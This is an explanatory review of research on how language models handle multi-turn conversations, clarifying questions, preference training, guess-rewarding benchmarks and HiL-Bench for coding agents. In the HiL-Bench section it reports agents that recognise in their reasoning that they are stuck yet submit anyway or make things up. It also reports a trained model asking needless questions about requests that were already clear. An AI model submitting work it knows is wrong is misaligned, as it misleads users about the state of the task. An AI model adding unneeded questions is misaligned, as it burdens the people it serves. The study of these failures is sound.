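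The last two columns look suspicious. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on split database queries, although they differ a good deal elsewhere. The best model on tool calls was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that came last on code, math and database queries. If these columns measured only how well a model follows a conversation, the stronger models would probably lead. Something in the set-up, such as the required format of the final answer, probably accounts for part of the fall. Intent-Eval also has no concatenated condition, so it can't separate the effect of turns from the effect of rewording.

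The math results are harder to explain away, and they conflict with the 3-point loss that Tack and colleagues measured. The two studies tested different models. Intent-Eval also releases one detail per turn until it has given them all, while the gradual condition in the July study adds only two messages after the first. Current models may handle a few late details but still have trouble with many.

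Intent-Eval's most original finding is that a model can act on a change the user considered and then rejected. In one problem, two people do 20 tasks each. Jairus gets $0.80 for every task but Jenny gets only $0.50, and the model has to work out the difference in their total pay. The correct answer is $6. Partway through, the user suggests changing Jairus's rate to $0.90, then decides against it. GPT-5.6 Luna used the rejected rate and answered $8.

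On average, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points and an accepted one by 5.5. When a rejection turned a correct result into a wrong one, the final answer contained the rejected value about 60% of the time. Even two extra questions that changed nothing, such as why the number of bags matters for the result, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Four rejected proposals in a row lowered it by an average of 20.8 points in the four models the researchers highlight.

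These errors also occur within a single turn. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points when the researchers put the whole task, along with the proposal and its rejection, into one message. Models have some difficulty separating what the user has mentioned from what the user wants, and conversations give them more opportunities to confuse the two.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training a model to match the word-by-word predictions of a second copy of itself. The model being trained was given the whole conversation, while the second copy was given only a complete statement of what the user finally wanted. Mean accuracy across four open models and all the conversation types rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, with no change to the chat format. The biggest gains were on tool calls, where one Gemma model went from 40% to 83% on plain split tasks after training on a few hundred examples. A gain that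 large suggests the model could already do the tasks. The training helped less with rejected proposals, where it worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

A model that scores high on split code tasks may still break working code in a long conversation. In the split tests, the user describes one function bit by bit. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the user keeps asking for changes to a working program, such as input checks, then support for more kinds of input, then caching. The researchers reran the original tests after every turn. Over eight turns, six models, most of them older, broke previously working behavior in 40% to 73% of the tasks.

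The most effective remedy was a program that tested each new version, restored the last working one if a test failed, and let the model try again. It raised the share of DeepSeek-V3's final programs that passed from 75.8% to 87.9%. This method suits code because a computer can check it without asking the user anything.

### Questions that need a search

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, also from September, Handa and Azad (2026) found a smaller loss when a search program retrieved documents before each reply and added them to the model's input. They split 750 questions that require several facts, and most of their 1.5 million simulated conversations used ten models with seven search methods. One question asks who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the split version, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the man starred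 in something, and finally names the series.

Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search program could use all the user's messages so far. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, but its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

The models attempted an answer in 44% of their replies and asked a single clarifying question in 41%. The users' wording may encourage these questions, since a user who wants to know "who married someone" gives the model little to guess from.

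Handa and Azad kept the concatenated condition, which separates the effect of rewording the question from the effect of spreading it over several turns. Averaged over the search methods, rewording caused the whole loss of about 5 points, because vague phrases such as "that person" make poor search queries. Spreading the same phrases over several turns made no further difference on average, though it improved results for the simplest keyword search because each turn brought another search.

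But splitting the task across turns also made the models worse at combining evidence. The overall scores can hide this, because a split conversation gets several searches and several attempts at an answer, and only the best attempt counts. When the researchers compared only cases where both versions had found every document they needed, the split version scored 11.6 points lower.

### A simulated user who never objects

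All these experiments use a simulated user. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) argues that the simulator's behavior may be part of the problem. The paper considers it reasonable for a model to offer a tentative answer to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and users usually want something to react to. A person would normally object to a wrong guess, but the simulated user just supplies the next detail, and the model may take that as approval.

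Clark and Brennan's account of grounding supports them, since it treats a fitting next turn as a sign of acceptance. If a model says that Jay needs three hours, a person who knows about the melting would probably answer "no, you forgot that some of them melt". A user who mentions the melting as one more fact gives a much weaker signal that the model is wrong. Intent-Eval's simulator goes further, since its instructions describe the user as lazy and require the simulator to ignore anything the model has calculated or guessed.

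A tentative answer need not be an error, and the 2025 experiment doesn't count it as one. On tasks with a right answer, a model gets full marks if any of its attempts is correct, no matter how many wrong ones came before. The low scores reflect conversations in which the model never gave a correct answer, even after the user had supplied all the information.

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by placing a second model between the user and the model doing the task. This mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score on tasks split across turns rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with about 91% when it received everything at once. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 53.6% to 73.9%, while an existing memory system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation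 raised it only to 56.5%.

These gains are large, but they fit the rival explanation equally well. One of the mediator's rules is to take facts only from the user and ignore the model's replies. That should help just as much whether the simulated user's silence misleads the model or the model relies too heavily on its own earlier answers. The mediator also replaces the user's messages without adding objections, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a user's objections would help.

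The paper's stronger claim is that bigger models and better training cannot close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about what the user wants. In these benchmarks, however, the conversation contains enough by the final turn. The concatenated condition shows that the user's pieces are enough to solve most tasks, and the mediator works from the same conversation. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on code also did not change, and Gemma-4-31B lost very little on search questions, which shows that some models can handle a user who never objects.

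It is less clear whether an explicit correction would rescue the others. When the user in the July study openly revised earlier details, GPT 5.5 lost only 2 points on math and 3 on database queries, which suggests that a plain correction often works. But that user was correcting their own statements, not the model's guesses. In Intent-Eval, the user also stated each decision plainly, yet the models often followed the version the user had dropped.

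The performance loss for real users is hard to predict. Laban and colleagues believe their figures are too low, because the simulated user always supplies every detail in the end and never gives up in frustration. But a real user who notices a wrong guess and says so might do better than the simulation. In the July study, most of the user's messages come from a script written before the conversation starts, so a model that asks a good clarifying question gets whatever detail was due next, whether or not that detail answers the question.

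## Training on one reply or on what follows it

Models in the split conversations usually tried to answer before they had the details they needed. One possible reason is that developers train chat models on judgments of single replies.

### What the annotator sees

Developers typically collect preference labels by showing an annotator the conversation so far and several candidates for the model's next reply. The annotator ranks the candidates without seeing how the conversation would continue after each one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, warn that annotators may therefore rank a complete answer based on a guess above a clarifying question.

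They asked several models who the highest-paid football player is. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, and Gemini named the American quarterback Joe Burrow. Neither reply mentioned that "football" can mean two sports. If two of three annotators have soccer in mind, the labels will favor Ronaldo and Benzema, and a model trained on many such labels may learn to give everyone the majority's answer.

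*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, by Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, adds that the annotator usually isn't the person who wrote the request. An annotator has to guess what that person wanted, and may like long, detailed replies more than the person would. The researchers used a language model to classify 600 real requests to chatbots, and it labeled more than 23% as missing something important. One user wanted to park near 72nd Street but didn't name the city. GPT-4 most often answered such requests directly.

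### Judging the reply after the question

Zhang, Knox and Choi collect what they call double-turn preferences. If a candidate reply is a clarifying question, the annotator answers it, the model replies again, and the annotator judges that second reply. If the candidate is a direct answer, the annotator judges it without a further exchange.

A poster by Zhang, Knox and Choi gives the example of someone who asks how many medals the US won at the 2016 Olympics. The country won 121 medals, 46 of them gold. Suppose 60% of the people who ask this mean all medals and 40% mean only gold. A direct reply of "121" satisfies 60% of them. If the model first asks which they mean, it can satisfy everyone, but this takes an extra exchange. Asking can therefore raise the share of satisfied users by up to 40 percentage points, and a model should ask if that gain outweighs the annoyance of the extra exchange.

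The gain from asking also depends on how well the model uses the user's reply. If the model gives the right number only half the time after the user clarifies, asking satisfies 50% of users, and answering directly scores higher at 60%. If the question misses the ambiguity, asking also satisfies 60%, and the method breaks the tie in favor of answering directly.

The method penalizes asking a question only through that tie-break. If 95% of users meant all medals, a good question would still score five points higher than answering directly, although most people would find it a nuisance. The experiments don't take such proportions into account, because the researchers simulate one user for each accepted answer, so both readings of the medal question would count equally.

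The researchers used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which earlier annotators had recorded acceptable answers. A small model played the user during training, and GPT-4 did in testing. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when a model finds more of the expected answers and adds fewer wrong ones.

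| F1 on 1,960 test questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The headline gain of 5% is the difference between the third and fourth rows, which is 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both rows describe models that always ask a question, so the gain shows that training on double-turn labels leads to better questions. It can't show that training on single-turn labels makes a model answer too soon. The single-turn labels also came from an existing reward model (a program that predicts people's preferences) trained on 3.8 million general comparisons, while the double-turn labels were specific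 to this task. That difference may account for some of the double-turn labels' advantage.

Deciding when to ask was much harder. The Llama 2 version that could choose asked a question 56% of the time. In 53.7% of cases, its choices agreed with people's labels of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognizing which questions it could safely answer at once, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choices.

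Surprisingly, asking also helped with questions that had only one accepted answer. Llama 2's score on these rose from 25.4 when it answered at once to 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang, Knox and Choi think clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user is given the expected answer, and its replies may reveal it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining ones could still hint at it. In one training example, the user asks whether the Red Army or the White Army won, and the clarifying question is whether they mean the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. The simulated user whose expected answer is "the White Army" replies that it was a specific battle, though a real person asking this wouldn't know who had won.

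### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and apply the idea to any kind of reply. For each candidate, their software simulates several ways the conversation could continue, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. It scores each continuation, and the reward for the candidate is the average:

reward = average of [ S − min(λN, 1) + J ]

S measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, N is the number of tokens in the conversation, and λ is the penalty per token. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is. The training used three continuations per candidate reply, each extending up to two turns ahead. For code and math, λ was 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses half a point and one of 2,000 tokens or more loses a full point. A long wrong guess or a pointless question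 therefore lowers the reward, even if the user later corrects the guess.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python language-processing library. One candidate reply is a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks a clarifying question about the user's preferences. A language model judging only the helpfulness of each reply preferred the complete function. Both replies scored zero for correctness, since the function was wrong and the clarifying question contained no code. The clarifying question scored far higher once the reward included simulated future turns. This is a single example with an AI judge, but the judge made the mistake that Zhang, Knox and Choi expect of human annotators.

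Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks: writing a document that resembles a real article, solving programming problems and solving hard math problems. They compared the trained model with the original, both with and without a prompt that encourages clarifying questions. The last column shows results for the version trained further on fresh simulated conversations, using pairs of better and worse replies.

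| | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: average pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Math: problems solved (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper's 18.5% average improvement in task performance is a relative gain over the better of the two comparison models. A rise from 11.0% to 13.0% on code, for example, counts as 18.2%. The absolute improvements are small, and on documents the prompt alone produced more than half of the total gain. But the trained model also kept conversations shorter, averaging 2,370 tokens on math compared with 2,900 for the prompted model.

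The researchers then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. People who used CollabLLM rated their documents 8.50 out of 10 on average. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a summary for general readers, reports that the assistant beat the best alternative by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, and that people spent 129 seconds less with it. The paper's larger figure, a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, equals the gap between the 56.9% of CollabLLM users who rated their document "very good" and the 39.3% of people using the original model who did.

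The time saved is probably the more important result, because it suggests that the questions didn't just add work. The prompted model, which also asked questions, took the longest. But every participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't measure how many people would have preferred to get a decent draft immediately and leave.

Google's method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, relies more on existing conversations. It treats what the assistant did at each turn of a recorded dialogue, asking or answering, as the right action (Chen and Sun, 2025, *Learning to clarify*). Another model writes a reply that takes the wrong action, which makes a pair to learn from. The model in training then writes its own reply. If it takes the wrong action, its reply becomes the bad example in the pair. If it takes the right one, a simulated user continues the conversation until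 the model gives an answer, and the whole exchange becomes the good or the bad example depending on whether that answer is correct.

The method raised a model's score for recognizing ambiguous questions about tables and text to 82.2 with only 50 training conversations, compared with 69.0 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. When Chen and Sun left out the simulated continuation, the model did worse over several turns and had particular trouble using its own clarifying questions. Unlike CollabLLM, this method needs someone to supply conversations in which the assistant asked at the right moments. Those examples give it some protection against asking needless questions.

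### Do single-turn labels cause premature answers?

Zhang, Knox and Choi "speculate" about the cause, and Herlihy and colleagues call their own explanation a conjecture. A new training method can improve a model even if the old one didn't cause the problem.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) comes closer to testing the cause. Using Clark and Brennan's idea of grounding, it measures how well a model's use of grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, agrees with what people do at the same point in a conversation. The researchers tested copies of an open Mistral model saved throughout its training. Fine-tuning on example conversations had no detectable effect on agreement, but agreement fell as preference training went on, with an average correlation of −0.79. A second method of preference training reduced agreement by 39.0%.

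The chat format stayed the same while the model changed, so the format can't explain the decline. But the experiment doesn't show which property of the labels was responsible, because annotators' preference for long replies could have the same effect as their inability to see the next turn.

Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the document task with rewards based either on the immediate reply or on the conversation up to one, two or three turns ahead. The models trained with later turns included wrote better documents, used fewer tokens and got higher ratings for interactivity. This is good evidence that judging single replies makes a model a worse conversational partner, at least when another language model does the judging. For a cleaner test of the claim about human labels, researchers could have the same annotators judge the same candidate replies twice, once immediately and once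 after the full exchange. They could then train one copy of a model on each set of labels and leave both copies free to ask or answer.

Training without human labels may cause a related problem. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on math problems, with a reward for each correct answer. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that models trained this way on single-turn problems become "effective solvers but poor revisers". They tend to repeat their first answer when they get another chance. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of distinct answers fell from 38.0% to 15.4% after this training. This habit would be harmful in a split conversation, where a late detail often makes the first answer wrong.

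The evidence that the interface isn't the main obstacle is stronger. CollabLLM and Google's model learned to ask useful questions in ordinary chat turns. Herlihy and colleagues used only a prompt, without training, to make GPT-4 ask more often when a request lacked details. The format probably still influences training, because chat software stores a conversation as a series of turns, which makes the next reply the obvious thing to show an annotator.

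The training experiments described here use small models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The leading companies publish little about how they collect labels for their largest models, so it is unclear how far these results apply to the products most people use.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, which may encourage premature answers too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" or a clarifying question earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure.

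Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, but the researchers think that "I don't know" might still score below a reply with invented facts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests announce a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 60% sure that the person asking about the Olympics means all medals. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average and the model should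 answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on average and the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

The medal example goes beyond the paper's theory. Kalai and colleagues define an error as something recognizable from the prompt and the reply alone, and they explicitly leave out cases where the user had a different meaning in mind. Their proposal would stop penalizing a model for declining to guess, but asking which medals the user means would still earn no more than "I don't know". A test can give credit for that question only if someone answers it and the model then gives a second reply to grade.

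A benchmark can't change a model by itself; its effect depends on what developers do to raise their scores. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but that most evaluations encourage guessing. A version of the paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also argues against using accuracy as the headline measure.

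Kalai and colleagues' argument and the one about preference labels could both be right, but they call for different remedies, because better labels would have little effect if developers kept picking whichever version of the model guessed best.

### Learning to please a simulated user

A model trained to ask questions may ask too many. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM only on the coding task, then tested it on ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%, so it asked needlessly almost three times as often. In the writing study, one participant complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

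The simulated user may be part of the problem. Its instructions for the document task are to minimize effort and to start with vague or incomplete demands, such as asking for "an essay on climate change" without mentioning the length or the need for references. Asking such a user a question nearly always helps. The simulated user can also consult the finished document, whereas a person may not know what they want until they see a draft.

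A poor simulator can also discourage good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a question according to how much the user's answer helps the model. The researchers checked by hand how two small simulators answered in eight ambiguous cases. The 7-billion-parameter simulator matched the user's intention in all eight, but the 3-billion-parameter one did so in only one. With the weaker simulator, a sensible question often gets a misleading answer and so receives little or no reward. The model trained with it recognized fewer of the ambiguous requests.

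Several recent projects try to make simulated users more realistic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge finds its messages hard to tell from a real user's. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains its simulator to predict what people wrote next in real conversations with assistants. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) focuses on people who leave more unsaid, many of whom have little technical experience. An agent trained only with articulate simulated users may serve these people badly.

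*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on whether skills learned from a simulator carry over to people. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. They removed 1 to 15 details from each detailed description of a photograph. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

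When allowed one question per missing detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When they couldn't ask anything, the original recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%. Training hadn't made the model better at guessing, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

When the trained model could decide how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. CollabLLM had the opposite problem. The model may have stopped early because it never practiced deciding when to stop. During training, the number of questions depended on how many details were missing or how patient the simulated user was.

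In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to recreate a photograph with either the trained or the original model. The assistant could ask up to 15 questions, and participants chose when to stop. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per image instead of 4.90, and their images came closer to the photograph. They finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, and conversations averaged 267 words instead of 195. Participants could look at the photograph the whole time, which makes questions much easier to answer than when someone is still working out what they want.

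The researchers had also trained a version of the model on impatient simulated users, who stopped answering after a random number of questions. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones. M R and colleagues suspect that real people keep answering until they feel they have covered everything important. If so, training with a random limit teaches a model the wrong lesson about what makes people lose patience.

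## When coding agents ask a person: HiL-Bench and the timing of questions

A coding agent with a question tool doesn't have to choose between asking and answering, as a chat model does. If that choice were the main reason models guess, agents with the tool should ask when information is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of early 2026 and found that they often didn't ask. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests.

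### Gaps that appear once the work has started

Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing test in which the agent changes a real software project. The other half come from BIRD, an existing test in which it writes a database query. Human experts planted three to five gaps in each task, for a total of 1,131. Of these gaps, 42% are missing details that the agent needs. For example, one task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no time given for what counts as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions. One task is about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

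Each gap had to be plausible in real work, prevent a correct solution, and have one exact answer that the agent could neither find nor guess. The experts rejected gaps such as an unstated number of retries, because an experienced developer would guess three. Trinh and colleagues also kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given every detail.

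Agents can find most of the gaps only by starting work. A request might mention "overcrowded" schools, and the agent has to look through the database to learn that nothing there defines the word. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the question tool but no way to inspect the database. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

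The tool is called ask_human, and the agent's instructions encourage it to ask about anything it can't resolve itself. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers in place of a human. If a question targets one of the planted gaps, the model returns the exact resolution for that gap. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". When the researchers checked the model's judgments against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

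### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues measure asking with two numbers. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%. An agent that resolved one gap with one question and guessed at the other four would have 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

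The pass rates below are the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| % | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
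| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. In the main text, the best scores when agents can ask questions are 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks, compared with 39.3% and 9.4% in the table.

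The pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they were, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Suppose Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of resolving each gap in a database task with four of them, independently of the others. It would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%.

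### How the models failed

The two GPT models asked too few questions. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 per task, and each question can resolve at most one gap, so they could not pass most tasks however good their questions were. A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs, and in its classification these models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. When a user wanted mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, GPT-5.4 used a column for economic resilience even though the notes stated that it didn't exist in the production database. Access to ask_human barely changed these failures, since the models rarely detected that anything was missing.

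Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too many questions on database tasks. It averaged 6.6 per task, and about a third of them targeted a gap. On software tasks it averaged 2.7 questions and behaved more like the GPT models.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models. It sometimes recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway, much like the reasoning models whose doubts didn't reach their replies. The researchers report this behavior in 45% of the database runs where the model pursued the wrong objective or made something up, but that is nine of 20 runs, all without a way to ask questions. When the model had a tool for asking, it did this in eight of 20.

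These profiles are plausible, but they depend on how a model sorted the failures. The model sorted them in nearly the same way when run again, and the researchers spot-checked the results, but they don't report how often its labels matched those made by people.

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or about a gap it had already resolved. At the end of the task, it also earned up to one point, equal to the share of gaps it had found.

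In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. A question with probability p of finding one earns 0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p is above about 15%. The reward therefore encourages asking even when five in six questions would fail to find a gap, which is far too many for most users. Even so, the trained model's precision improved along with its recall. Its pass rate also rose, although the reward didn't count solving the task. Training on database tasks improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Still, the transfer suggests that the model learned more than which details tend to be missing from a database query.

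### Newer models and other software

Models released since then do much better. On December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' live leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and Grok 4.7 at 76.00. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32. These appear to be pass rates over both halves of the benchmark, since the leaderboard scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex match the paper's combined figures.

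Several other old scores differ between the paper and the leaderboard. Opus 4.6 scores 24 in the paper but 38.33 on the leaderboard, and three other models also score 11 to 15 points higher on the leaderboard. Scale Labs gives no reason, so it is safer to compare scores within the leaderboard. Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 there, and comes close to the 80% that Opus 4.6 averaged when it had every detail from the start. The paper's conclusion that no leading model can judge when to ask is therefore out of date, though the newest models might score even higher with full information.

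It isn't clear what caused the improvement. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained on tasks like them. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks could show whether they did, but the leaderboard gives only one score per model. Newer models also don't always score higher than older ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.33 and GPT-5.5 scores 39.67.

Nearly all these scores come from the same harness, the program that runs a model and gives it tools. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from May, ran the tasks in the harnesses that people use. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity each have a question tool, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases, the harness strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code.

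The researchers then added the ask_human tool and instructions on when and how to ask. With the best instructions for each, Codex's pass rate rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only from 3% to 15%. When told that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per successful run. That instruction helped Claude Code less than removing a clause that let the agent skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer.

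The models didn't change in this experiment, so its software and instructions were much of the reason Codex asked so little. But a question tool is evidently not enough to make an agent ask, since OpenCode, which has none of its own, also asked very little when the researchers gave it one.

### Gaps that a person can't fill

HiL-Bench is a good test of whether agents notice gaps that only a person can fill, but its design leaves out some situations that make asking difficult. The simulated human knows every missing detail and answers at once. A real colleague might say either option is fine, or might not know. A sensible question that the experts didn't anticipate gets the reply "irrelevant question" and lowers the agent's precision.

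An agent also fails a HiL-Bench task if it leaves any gap unresolved. In ordinary work, many missing details have an obvious default or are easy to change later, and a good agent would make a choice and mention it. The experts excluded such details, so guessing nearly always fails. Because every task also has at least three gaps, telling an agent that it will fail unless it asks is good advice on HiL-Bench, but it could be terrible advice when a user's request is already complete.

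The software half may also include broken tasks. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. But Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that top models could solve with full information, which should have removed the impossible ones.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark with the opposite design, in which the user doesn't know about the missing requirements but the agent can find them in the project. In one task, payments keep timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so the agent has to read the logs to find out.

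Eight leading models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on these tasks than when they had a full description of the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. A mode in which the agent plans before acting didn't improve the success rate of any of the three models tested with it.

The researchers also examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. If that is typical, a good agent would resolve about half of these omissions by itself. Telling Claude Code not to rely on answers implied by the code improved its HiL-Bench score, but that would be the wrong instruction for tasks like the payment one.

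### When the answer arrives

An agent that asks the right question may still ask it too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a run. They used 84 tasks with missing information and first recorded how many actions each model needed with complete instructions. They then turned off the question tool and supplied the missing information in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. A typical message began with "By the way" and asked for the result in CSV, a simple spreadsheet format. The agent didn't have to notice that anything was missing, so the experiment measures the value of the answer separately from the ability to ask for it.

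The researchers distinguish four kinds of missing information:

- Goal: what the agent should deliver, such as the file format.
- Input: where to find the data.
- Constraint: rules the result must follow, such as a date range.
- Context: background knowledge about the subject.

They expected an answer to lose value as more of the agent's work came to depend on the missing detail. If C is the share of the actions so far that depend on it, they write:

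value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

If an agent has taken ten actions and six of them assumed the wrong file format, asking about the format at that point could recover at most 40% of the benefit of asking at the start. The researchers expected the share of actions based on a wrong assumption to rise quickly when the assumption is about the goal, which affects nearly everything the agent does, and more slowly when it is about inputs.

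The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that need 6 to 20 actions, and from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Information supplied | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks (18 cases) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, short tasks (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
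| Goal, software (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
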